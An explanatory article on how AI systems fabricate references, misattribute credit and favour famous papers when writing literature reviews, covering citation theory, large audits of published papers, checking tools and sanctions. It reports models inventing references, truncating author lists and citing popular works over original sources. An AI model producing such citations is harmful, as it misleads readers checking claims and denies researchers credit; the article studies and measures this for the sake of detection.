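# Popularity bias and misattribution in AI-generated citations and literature summaries

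## How AI systems come to cite, and how credit goes wrong

A citation points from a passage in one work to another work that bears on it. Researchers use citations to support claims, let readers check those claims, and give credit. Language models (AI systems trained to predict text, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini) now suggest references, draft the related-work sections of papers and write entire literature reviews. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) documents that references to nonexistent works have multiplied since researchers began using these models. Even a reference to a real paper can credit the wrong people for an idea. Models also tend to cite famous work. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models filled gaps in papers with more highly cited references than the human authors had chosen for the same spot.

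### What a citation does

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), the sociologist Robert K. Merton described two purposes of citations. They send readers to the source, where they can judge the claim for themselves and perhaps find material that the citing author passed over. They also give credit. In Merton's account, scientists come to own a result by giving it away, since anyone may use what they publish but owes them an acknowledgment for it. He called each reference a "pellet of peer recognition" and thought that income and advancement in science derive from that recognition. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, likewise describes attribution as both a reward for authors and the infrastructure that lets readers trace claims to their sources.

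A citation can support a claim without crediting the people who discovered it, as when an author cites a recent survey article whose writers had no part in the discovery. In *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, Radu and Rocher (2026) count two errors when an author cites a famous figure and overlooks the original source: the author credits the wrong person and reveals a limited understanding of the scholarship.

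### Credit was uneven before AI

Twenty years before his essay on the two jobs, Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), had described how recognition piles up on scientists who already have it. Eminent scientists get a great deal of credit for a given contribution, and unknown ones get little for a comparable contribution. He named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which everyone who has receives more and whoever has not loses even what he has. His main evidence came from interviews that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had held with Nobel laureates. They reported the pattern mostly in two situations: joint papers by people of unequal fame, and discoveries that a famous and an obscure scientist made independently. Merton put some weight on the fact that the laureates were admitting to an undeserved benefit and had no grievance to air. (He also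 conceded, by 1973, that he had drawn on Zuckerman's material so heavily that the 1968 paper should have carried her name as well as his.)

Interviews are weak evidence, but citation counts are available for some cases. The biologists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two papers back to back in one journal issue, one describing a method and the other applying it. They had done all the work together and took turns as first author. Lewontin was better known, and his first-author paper received about 525 citations, compared with about 310 for Hubby's. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the difference to the Matthew effect, though a method and its application might well attract different numbers of readers anyway.

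Merton thought the effect had some benefits, because nobody can read everything and a known name helps good work get noticed. This is the best argument for letting fame guide a search, and it applies equally to a machine with a million abstracts to sort. Merton cited a survey in which the authors' identity accounted for 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' choices of what to read. But he worried that readers would come to treat a known name as an authority and leave equally good, obscure work unread.

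The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), modelled mathematically how success breeds success. In his model, an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing red counts as a success, and the player puts the ball back along with an extra red one. After *n* successes the urn holds *n* + 1 red balls and one black, so the chance of another success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If players draw from 1,000 such urns, stopping at the first black ball in each, on average 1,000/(*n* + 1) urns will reach at least *n* successes. About 500 will have no successes, while 100 will have nine or more and 10 will have ninety-nine or more.

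All the urns started out identical, so a rule that rewards past success is enough, with luck, to produce a few very successful urns and many unsuccessful ones. For citations, Price counted publication as a paper's first success and let the chance of a new citation grow in proportion to the paper's total successes. In the simplest version, a paper with nine citations is therefore ten times as likely to receive the next one as a paper with none. He called this cumulative advantage and distinguished it from the Matthew effect, named for a Gospel verse in which the poor lose what they have. An uncited paper loses nothing in Price's model, because the model doesn't count going uncited as an event.

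A reference list full of famous papers doesn't by itself show that an AI system did anything wrong, because human lists are skewed too. Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of merit, since they partly reflect earlier luck. AI readers respond to earlier popularity as well. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) had AI agents pick economics papers from titles and abstracts, and some agents could see what earlier agents had picked. When he gave randomly chosen papers five selections to start with, later agents picked those papers 46 percentage points more often. The agents were not writing references, but the experiment is close to Price's urn because the head start had nothing to do with quality.

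### One citation from start to finish

Every check that follows uses the same invented example, in which an AI system writes a literature review on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. The review has 100 references and 160 claim-citation pairs. Each pair is one claim in the text and one reference attached to it, so a paper that backs three claims appears in three pairs, and a claim with two references makes two pairs. One sentence in the review reads, "Training on human ratings makes models more likely to agree with a user's stated opinion," and has a single reference.

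A citation may come from training alone, with no search, which makes it a reference from memory. A language model produces likely sequences of words and does not store a library catalogue. *GhostCite* (2026) explains that the model therefore builds references by combining names, venues and terms that often occur together in a field, such as an author called "Vaswani" and a conference called "NeurIPS". Because references follow a rigid format, an invented one looks exactly like a real one. The same process can also attach the wrong year or co-author to a real paper, or produce an idea with no reference at all. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, stresses that current models keep no record linking the text they generate to the documents behind it.

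The alternative is a retrieved reference, which the model picks from works supplied by a search tool or a user. In *ReCite*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes its candidates only from a real database of papers, and they point out that this rules out invented papers by construction. That holds only if the software limits the final reference list to the search results. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied systems that write research reports from the web, and still had to screen out URLs that did not appear in the systems' search logs.

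Search adds errors of its own, starting with the papers it can't reach. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers scientific questions using 45 million open-access papers, split into blocks of 250 words. *Nature* has since accepted a version of the paper (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026). For each question, the system collects the 100 blocks closest to it in content, the top ten papers for each set of keywords in the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, and ten results from a web search of academic sites. If a paper from the web search is not open access, the system uses only its abstract. All of these searches could easily miss an early paper on sycophancy that was behind a paywall or used another word for it. The review would then credit whoever described the idea later in more familiar terms.

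A second model then ranks the blocks by processing each one together with the question and scoring how well they fit. OpenScholar adds each paper's scaled citation count to this score. The keyword search has already sorted its results by citation count, so popularity affects the selection twice before the system writes anything. *OpenScholar* does not test the effect of this separately, but *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) reports a relevant experiment, in which papers were ranked to recover those cited in published reviews. Adding citation counts to the ranking generally made the match worse, at every weight tried. The human reviewers apparently had no strong preference for highly cited papers among those on the same topic. The experiment used only one dataset, and matching human reviews is not the same as giving credit where it is due. Still, the result is evidence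 against the idea that a system must favour popular papers to cite as reviewers do.

The model then selects papers from the ranked list. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) categorized the phrases in model responses that justified a selection on grounds other than content. Of these phrases, 38 percent mentioned citations and 28 percent mentioned impact. These percentages show which kinds of prestige the responses mentioned but not how often they mentioned prestige at all, and the stated reason for a selection may not be what produced it. But selection is clearly one point where a fair list of candidates can become a lopsided list of references.

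Finally, the model writes the sentence and attaches the reference. Hirsch and colleagues distinguish four mistakes here: the statement goes beyond the material the model was given, it rests on material that had no source, it has no reference, or its references cover only part of what it draws on. In large systems, the material may pass through several AI agents, any of which can introduce errors. Hirsch and colleagues traced faulty sentences in finished reports back through this chain and, in the system AI-Q, attributed 85 percent of the errors to the agent that assembles the final text. They started from the end and stopped at the first fault they found, so their method tends to attribute errors to later stages.

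After drafting, OpenScholar's model also looks for statements that need a reference and lack one, and inserts a reference to a retrieved passage that supports them. This step checks only for support, not for who had the idea first, so a survey from last year that restates the finding will pass.

### Six failures

Each of these accidents causes a different kind of error in the text, and an auditor has to check for each one differently. All the examples come from the invented review.

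1. The work does not exist. The review cites a 2023 paper on flattery in chatbots that nobody ever wrote. This is a fabricated reference, often called a hallucinated one.
2. The work exists but its authors or details are wrong. A real paper appears under the wrong first author and a year too late.
3. The work does not support the claim. The review states that sycophancy grows with the size of the model and cites a real paper that tested models of one size only.
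4. A later work gets the first source's credit. The review credits a well-known 2024 paper with a test that a little-read workshop paper had introduced two years before.
5. No one gets credit. The review explains somebody's method for measuring sycophancy as if it were general knowledge, with no reference.
6. Each citation is sound but the selection is skewed. All 100 references are real and apt, and wherever several papers would have served, the review names the most famous.

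People often use the word "hallucination" for several kinds of citation error. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) objects to this and separates wrong details, untraceable references and misattributed findings. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) also distinguishes inventing a paper from corrupting the record of a real one. These distinctions matter in practice because different errors need different checks. *CiteCheck* (2026) presents a tool that looks references up in scholarly databases, which can catch a made-up paper or a wrong author, and describes it as a complement to checking whether the source supports the claim. Humans also make most of these errors, and did so long before AI. *GhostCite* attributes the older mistakes to carelessness, whereas models generate fabrications systematically.

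A citation can look credible without supporting the claim it is attached to. Huang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the success of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, in processing language. A similarity search may return the paper that applied Transformers to images. That paper is real, famous and uses many of the same terms, but it is not evidence for the sentence.

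Displaced credit occurs when a citation goes to a later and usually better-known work instead of the first source, which is the work that first set out the idea, method or result, as far as specialists can establish. This error is harder to catch because the cited work may exist and support the claim. Identifying the first source takes knowledge of the field's history, and specialists may disagree.

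It is not always clear when a source needs credit. Some ideas have become so familiar that nobody names their origin any more. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", and he thought that in many such cases informed readers recognise the source anyway. A review of sycophancy needs no reference for the notion of an average, but it does need one for a measure that a particular team devised three years ago. Mossel worries about missing credit for work of the second kind. He describes how the problem can spread when a model reports that it could not find a result by searching and the user then declares the result new. His paper is an argument and does not count how often this happens.

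Unlike the other problems, skewed selection can't be found by inspecting citations one at a time. Suppose that for each of twenty claims in the invented review, two papers were equally suitable, one famous and one obscure, and the model cited the famous one every time. No single choice is wrong, so an auditor checking each citation would pass them all. Yet choosing by coin toss would produce this result only about once in a million tries. The fault, if it is one, is in the pattern. Detecting it requires the candidate pool (the relevant papers that could have been cited) and a baseline citation pattern to compare the model with, and the review contains neither. The baseline could be a coin toss or the habits of human authors, and a list can look skewed against the first but ordinary against the second. Popularity bias therefore means choosing highly cited works more often than a stated baseline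 would.

If every citation is sound, a reader checking a claim is mostly unharmed, but researchers whose work is passed over, as with the twenty obscure papers, still lose credit. In Price's model, each extra citation to an already well-cited paper also makes that paper more likely to be cited again.

### Attribution fidelity

Attribution fidelity is the extent to which a text's citations name real works, describe them correctly and credit the people who did the work. It is best understood as a set of measures, reported separately, one for each type of failure.

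The measures count different things. In the invented review, existence and correct details apply to the 100 references, while support applies to the 160 claim-citation pairs. Displaced credit can arise only in pairs that credit someone with an idea, method or result. Missing credit falls outside the 160 pairs because an absent reference forms no pair, so the auditor must look for it in the sentences without citations. Skew is a property of the whole list, and it has no natural perfect score because the right amount of famous work depends on the baseline.

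Averaging these measures into one number would hide differences that matter to readers. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that every reference in one review exists, 90 percent of its citations support the claims they are attached to, and half of its credit for ideas goes to the right people. A second review scores 80 percent on all three measures. Both average 80 percent, but a doctor checking a dosage would have good reason to prefer the first, while a historian of the field would have good reason to prefer the second.

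A single score would also hide the tradeoffs made to improve it. A developer can raise the support score by steering the model towards well-known surveys, which state most claims plainly, but each such swap may take credit from the original source. The developer can also make the model cite only when it finds a very close match, which reduces the number of citations that don't support their claims but leaves more ideas uncited.

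## Checking that the cited works exist and are described correctly

Checking whether a cited work exists requires no knowledge of its subject, and software can do most of the checking, so researchers have run this check on millions of papers. Their results depend heavily on how they match references to records.

### Matching references to records

An auditor starts by extracting the reference list from the file, and this step can introduce errors. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) audited papers from natural language processing conferences. The extraction program they tried often failed to extract the whole list when it ran over several pages. It recovered only about 10 references from some papers that had 50, so the researchers had to run another program first to locate the lists.

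Software next parses each reference into authors, title, year and venue. It then looks for the title in bibliographic databases such as Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex (a free catalogue of scholarly work) and Crossref, which registers the permanent identifiers (DOIs) that publishers give to papers. Titles pick up typing errors and lose their subtitles, so most auditors don't insist on an exact match and instead set a threshold for how similar two titles must be. Sakai and colleagues computed

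similarity = 1 − *d*/*L*

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes (insertions, deletions or substitutions) that turns one title into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer title. They accepted a match at 0.9 or above. Suppose the invented review of sycophancy cites a real paper with a 40-character title and gets five characters wrong. The title scores 1 − 5/40 = 0.875 and goes unmatched.

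A lower threshold would accept that paper, but also more invented references. Even 0.9 is lenient. The titles "Measuring sycophancy in large language models" and "Reducing sycophancy in large language models" are four changes apart in 45 characters, which gives 0.91. If only one of those papers existed, a reference to the other would pass. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) required identical titles, and its software then left around 5 to 10 references per paper for a person to check.

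References that remain unmatched go through a wider search, usually of Google Scholar and the open web, and then to a human. Bienz and colleagues checked what was printed on the cited pages of the cited volume. In the invented review, the databases have no match for 9 of the 100 references. A search by hand shows that 6 of the 9 are real, consisting of forum posts, posts on the blogs of AI labs, and the paper with the misspelled title. No search finds the other 3, and the proceedings cited for them contain nothing similar.

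In this review, 3 percent of the references are fabricated, and only a third of the flags were right. The 3 percent figure is a direct count for this review, but it is much less certain as an estimate of how often the same system would fabricate references in similar reviews, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.0 to 8.5 percent.

One in three is a good hit rate. Sakai and colleagues flagged 2,950 papers and confirmed a fabricated reference in 295 of them. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, searched by hand for 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and confirmed 30. They also checked 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229, the printed reference was correct but the publisher's data was garbled, often because of a special character ("Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar"). Another 188 were acceptable variants.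 A review of AI safety research will probably produce more false flags than a review of cardiology, since more of its sources are forum and blog posts that the databases don't cover.

A paper with several flagged references is more likely to contain a fabricated one, because parsing errors rarely cause several flags in the same reference list. In the audit by Sakai and colleagues, about 5 percent of papers with one flagged reference contained a fabricated reference, compared with 61 percent of papers with four.

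A matching database entry doesn't prove that a paper exists. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper on "distraction-based" attacks on language models, supposedly from a 2024 conference. More than one published paper cited it. Bienz and colleagues traced another title to an unfinished text with empty figures on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload papers. Someone had posted it on the submission deadline for the conference where the paper citing it appeared. Authors can therefore pick up a fabricated reference from a search engine without using AI, and each such entry makes the databases slightly less useful for checking citations.

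The auditor still has to compare the details, because a title search alone would not catch wrong authors. In the invented review, 5 of the 97 real works are listed with the wrong authors, which leaves 92 references that name a real work and its correct authors.

Of the 30 confirmed references that Denny and colleagues describe as hallucinated, 13 were complete inventions and 17 had a real title with at least some invented authors. One of the 17 credited a real paper on AI code generation to three prominent computing education researchers who hadn't written it. On a strict reading, these 17 are real works with wrong details, because a reader can still find the paper, but the actual authors still lose their credit.

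### How many fabricated references get published

The audit that spans the most disciplines is *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, which Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026. It covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives: arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers in social science, law and the humanities) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles, of which the team sampled 10 percent). The first database search matched 95.1 percent of the references, leaving more than five million unmatched. The team removed websites and other non-academic sources, repaired badly parsed titles and searched again, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54 percent. A Google Scholar search then found some of the rest.

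Too many unmatched references remained to check by hand, so the team estimated the share of references that were fabricated without identifying individual ones. It measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before 2023, when few authors used language models. As a hypothetical example, if 1.0 percent of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4 percent had none in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.4 percent. The actual calculation uses a regression based on the same idea.

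Misparsed titles and obscure journals don't distort this method's estimate if they are as common now as they were before. The estimate would fail if authors had started citing many more sources that the databases don't cover, or if the databases were slow to add recent papers. However, the unmatched share held steady until late 2022 and climbed fastest from mid-2024. arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had higher rates, with a correlation of 0.44. Changes in citation habits or database coverage could still account for some of the rise, but these two patterns make them an unlikely explanation for most of it.

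By August 2025, an estimated 0.39 percent of references on arXiv were fabricated, compared with 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 1.91 percent on SSRN and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central. Extending the trend to the end of the year gave 146,932 fabricated references for 2025. The August total behind that estimate was about 12,700, apparently scaled up from the sample. PubMed Central accounted for 8,140 of these, nearly two thirds, while SSRN added only 767 despite its higher rate. Zhao's team considers the annual total a lower bound because it allowed for spelling errors when matching references and looked only for invented titles.

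Most affected papers have only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Readers get little warning, because an invented reference usually appears among dozens of sound ones. Small teams and newcomers produced more than their share of invented references. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62 percent less before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. Fabricated references that named real researchers tended to name prominent ones.

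Moderators and journals catch some fabricated references. Zhao's team obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and found a fabrication rate of 2.2 percent by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. But arXiv accepts most submissions, and the team estimates that 78.8 percent of nonexistent references passed moderation. Moderators were not auditing reference lists, so this is a poor measure of their work. The team also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3 percent of the fabricated references remained. That figure covers only published preprints, and reviewers may have stopped others. Journals in the top tenth by impact had fewer fabricated references and those in the bottom tenth had more, but there was no steady trend in between.

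Also in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers as a letter in *The Lancet*. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes the method. The team took nearly 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article. If a reference's details didn't match its identifier, the team searched four databases for the work. They classed the reference as an error if it matched another real publication and as fabricated if it matched nothing. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, as Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed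 papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) also reports.

Sakai and colleagues studied 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences in natural language processing. They confirmed fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28 to 2.59 percent of papers. The share was 3.7 percent at EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six meetings.

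All three audits found steep growth, but their latest figures don't show that biomedicine has several times fewer fabricated references than language research, because Zhao's team reports a share of references while the other two report a share of papers, and a paper has dozens of references. The methods differ even more than the units. Zhao's and Topaz's teams both examined PubMed Central, a few months apart, so their results can be roughly compared. Papers in Zhao's sample have 51 references on average, and 0.27 percent of those comes to about 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That is 27 times the 51 per 10,000 papers that Topaz and colleagues found in the last quarter of 2025.

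Much of the gap probably comes from Topaz's use of PubMed identifiers. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so an invented reference enters the audit only if it carries another paper's number. References without a number, nearly a quarter of the total, are excluded, and inventions are likely to be concentrated among them. The team also estimated how many of its flags were right but not how many fabrications it missed, so its count is best read as a minimum. Zhao's estimate could be too high, because it includes any growth in real works that the databases don't cover, or too low, because it leaves out fabrications that enough papers have copied to look genuine on Google Scholar.

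In the conference audit, Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own venues, and they stopped at the first confirmed case in each paper. They counted a reference as fabricated even if a similar paper existed, as long as at least two key details were wrong. Each audit is a fair guide to the trend it measured, but the audits are a poor basis for comparing fields.

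In the cleanest before-and-after comparison, though a small one, Bienz and colleagues checked all the 2021 and 2025 papers from four supercomputing conferences. They found nothing suspicious in the 2021 papers, but 13 of the 353 papers from 2025 contained 38 references whose titles didn't exist where cited. Some of these were rewordings of real titles. All four conferences required authors to disclose AI use, but no authors disclosed using it for citations. The results are consistent with AI causing the increase, but an audit of finished papers can't prove where a particular reference came from.

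### Citing from memory and citing with search

Authors, reviewers and editors can remove bad references before a paper is published, so researchers have to prompt models directly to learn what they produce. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55 percent of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18 percent of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. People still quote these rates, but few researchers would now use those models.

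*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) repeated the exercise with ten later models, none of which could search. Their fabrication rates ran from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Between generations, the rate for OpenAI's small model fell from 45.3 to 11.4 percent, while the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8 to 56.8 percent. GPT-5-mini also gave less than half as many references as its predecessor, so some of its improvement may come from leaving out references it was less likely to get right. Most of the ten were small or older models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest ones.

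These fabrication rates are probably too high. Naser scored each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for authors and year, and accepted only those with 80 or more. But when Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, 71 turned out to be real, as did 8 of 75 with lower scores. The scoring also treats partly correct references oddly. A real title with the right year and entirely false authors gets 80 points and is accepted, but if the year is also wrong, the reference gets 60 and counts as fabricated.

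All ten models fabricated citations more often when the prompt asked for recent work than when it asked for foundational work. This is plausible, since old and famous papers will appear many times in a model's training data. The size of the rates is harder to trust. Naser gives overall rates of 74.1 percent for recent work and 55.0 percent for foundational work, which seem inconsistent with a table in which no model exceeds 56.8 percent.

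Naser also found that when at least three models named the same work, it was real 95.6 percent of the time. But works that several models name are likely to be well known, so a researcher who relied on this simple check could remove fabricated references and end up with a list skewed further toward well-known works.

Web search changes the kinds of errors models make. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search switched on. Each prompt gave a real paper's title and authors, shortened to "et al." after the first author if there were three or more, and asked for its record in BibTeX, a standard format for references. This task is much easier than producing a reading list, so the results can't be compared directly with Naser's. Across 931 papers, the models got 83.6 percent of the fields right, left out 10.1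 percent and invented only 1.8 percent. But just 50.9 percent of the records were entirely correct.

Many of these errors are trivial, such as a missing issue number, but errors in the author list affect who gets credit. The main score required only the first author's surname, which the prompt had already supplied, and the models got it right about 91 percent of the time. When the test required every author's surname, accuracy fell to about 80 percent. Formatting differences explain some of that drop, but most commonly the model found the right paper and shortened its author list.

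Accuracy also depended on how well known the paper was. The models got 92.7 percent of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0 percent for little-cited ones and 65.0 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026. They gave complete author lists for 87.4 percent of the highly cited papers and 77.0 percent of the little-cited ones, so even when an obscure paper is cited, the reference is more likely to leave out some of its authors. Better search narrows the gap. Gemini's accuracy fell by only 9.7 points between popular and recent papers, compared with 38.7 for Claude.

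In the same study, the researchers tested a program that takes a paper's identifier and fetches the official entry, which the model then uses to correct its draft. The share of fully correct records rose from 50.9 to 78.3 percent. Some of this gain came from the study's design, because the researchers had used the same program to help compile their answer key. Even so, there is little reason to have a language model generate page numbers that a database can supply.

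Bienz and colleagues had a similar experience with ChatGPT 5. It regularly gave them references with extra words, wrong authors and dead DOIs, but they could not get it to invent a whole paper. They expect complete fabrications to disappear as models improve. But in Zhao's data, the published rate was still climbing in 2025, when search tools were already common. Zhao's team suggests that search and research agents may have contributed by automating citation. Another possibility is that many authors kept using weaker models or kept search turned off. The audits can't distinguish between these explanations.

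### What checking tools catch and miss

Several free programs now automate the matching procedure. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found that 33 had problems, from wrong DOIs to untraceable works, and 71 were sound.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
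|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The best tools miss very few problems, but they also flag about half of the correct references. HalluCiteChecker raises the fewest false alarms but misses nearly half of the problems. HalRef is designed for papers in the ACL conference format, which may partly explain its poor results.

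These figures would look worse on an ordinary reference list, where fewer than the test's almost one in three references would be bad. The invented review has 8 problem references (3 fabricated and 5 with the wrong authors) and 92 others. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would catch all 8, give or take one, and wrongly flag about 47 of the others, so only about one flag in seven would be right. The rates are rough because they come from three documents, and a cleaner file format would probably improve them. But an editor who rejected papers because of such flags would mostly punish innocent authors.

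The tools are still worth using as a first pass, because checking 55 references by hand is less work than checking 100. Naser's study offers another way to decide which references to check first, a classifier that reads only the text of a reference without consulting a database. Given one real and one fabricated reference, it rates the fabricated one as more suspicious about 88 percent of the time, or 83 percent for references from a model not represented in its training data. Fabricated references evidently contain some statistical patterns that a human reader would miss.

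### Sanctions

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that authors could lose the right to submit for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. 404 Media reported that his examples included hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make changes. In his view, such evidence means nothing in the paper can be trusted. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, pointed out that Dietterich announced this in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page. According to TechSpot, moderators must verify the evidence before imposing a penalty, and authors can appeal.

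arXiv's terms for returning seem to have softened, or at least become clearer. Tay summarized the announcement as saying that, after the year is up, arXiv will take further papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told the CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and that arXiv will require peer-reviewed work in "a number of cases", typically for three submissions. He described the policy as enforcement of existing standards. All co-authors normally share responsibility for a paper, unless somebody added their names without asking.

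Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for the 2026 ACL conference found citations to nonexistent literature in more than 100 accepted papers. The organizers then issued a statement on desk-rejecting such papers, or turning them down without further review. In computing education, Denny and colleagues note that some venues now list fabricated references as grounds for desk rejection. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes much of that field's work, warns that integrity problems caused by AI may lead to retraction.

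Researchers disagree about whether to penalize fake citations. Sakai and colleagues argue against punishing authors immediately, since a false entry may come from Google Scholar or a reference manager. They would rather give authors a tool to run before submission. Bienz and colleagues suggest that conferences could treat fake citations as misconduct comparable to fabricating results. Sakai and colleagues are right that a fabricated reference doesn't prove that the person citing it used AI. But it is good evidence that this person never opened the cited paper, and getting the entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager doesn't excuse that.

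Enforcement may matter more than the wording of the rules. Times Higher Education reports in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that research integrity experts welcomed the arXiv ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale. Gault (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv have doubled in two years and that its moderators are struggling to keep up. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two papers a month, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026). The ban also gives authors a reason to run a reference checker before they submit, which removes the references that could get them banned even if nobody has read the remaining papers.

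## Checking what the text says about the works it cites

Even when a cited paper exists and its authors are listed correctly, it may not support the sentence that cites it. Human writers often make this mistake. *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that judged 39 percent of sampled biomedical citations inaccurate, and others that found misquotation rates of 10 to 25 percent in various disciplines. The audits define errors differently, but they suggest that an AI-written review in which 80 percent of citations support the text may be no worse than many journal articles.

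### Grading a claim against its source

An auditor begins by splitting the text into claim-citation pairs, which takes some guesswork because a single reference at the end of a paragraph might belong to the last sentence or to all of them. The software used in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) assigns such a reference to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no reference of its own. This fits how models tend to place references, but it also creates some unintended pairs, which will usually fail. The software also grades each pair separately, so if a sentence combines facts from two papers, both pairs can fail even though the papers together support it.

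The auditor then has to find the passage in the cited work that bears on the claim. Li and colleagues built a system that does this in stages to save computing time on easy cases. It divides the cited paper into paragraphs, picks the ten closest in meaning to the claim, and ranks those again to keep the best three. A small model reads these paragraphs three sentences at a time and estimates how likely the sentences are to imply the claim or contradict it. If either estimate exceeds 90 percent, the system accepts that verdict. Otherwise it repeats the test with the sentences around the claim included, and sends whatever is still unclear to a larger reasoning model, which compares the claim with the passages several times. When fewer than 60 percent of those judgments agree, the system marks the case undecidable and shows the passages to a person.

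A search for similar passages can miss a caveat elsewhere in the paper, because the caveat may share few words with the claim it undermines. Paywalls are a bigger obstacle. When the system can't get the full text, it collects open-access papers that cite the same work and compares their descriptions of it with the one being checked. This is better than no check, but authors copy descriptions from one another, so a misreading that enough of them had copied would pass.

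The last step is to grade how well the cited paper supports the claim. The invented review contains the sentence "Training on human ratings makes models more likely to agree with a user's stated opinion." This claim is supported if the paper compared models before and after such training and found more agreement afterwards. It is partly supported if the paper found the increase in only two of five models. It is unsupported if the paper showed only that people give higher ratings to answers they agree with, because the paper then didn't measure the effect of the training.

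The auditor of the invented review sets aside the pairs that cite its 3 fabricated references, since there is nothing to read, and draws 80 of the remaining pairs at random. Of these, 60 are supported, 12 are partly supported and 8 are unsupported. The support rate is therefore 75 percent counting only full support, or 90 percent counting partial support too. Because the auditor has read about half of the pairs, the 75 percent figure is fairly precise for this review, with a 95 percent interval of about 68 to 82 percent. For similar reviews by the same system, the interval is at least as wide as 65 to 83 percent, and probably wider, since pairs from one review share a topic and many of their sources.

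### How far graders agree

Careful grading is slow. Hirsch and colleagues' human graders took about 10 minutes per sentence, so 80 pairs would take more than 13 hours. Most large studies therefore use a language model as the grader and compare its grades with human grades on a small sample.

The simplest comparison is the share of pairs on which two graders agree, but this looks impressive whenever one grade is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

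κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share to expect if each grader handed out grades at random in their usual proportions. Suppose a second person grades the 80 pairs and marks 56 supported, 16 partly supported and 8 unsupported, agreeing with the first on 68 pairs, or 85 percent. Chance alone would give 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.565, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.565)/(1 − 0.565), or about 0.66. A lazy grader who marked every pair as supported would agree with the first person 75 percent of the time and have a kappa of zero.

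Researchers conventionally describe a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 as substantial agreement. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, two graduate students labelled the same 50 sentences and reached 0.71. The automated method scored 0.62 against the labels the humans settled on. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) also found 0.71 between human assessors, and an average of 0.68 between the humans and the model grader, on 100 judgments. Model graders thus seem to agree with humans almost as much as humans agree with each other on this task, although these samples are too small to establish the size of the gap.

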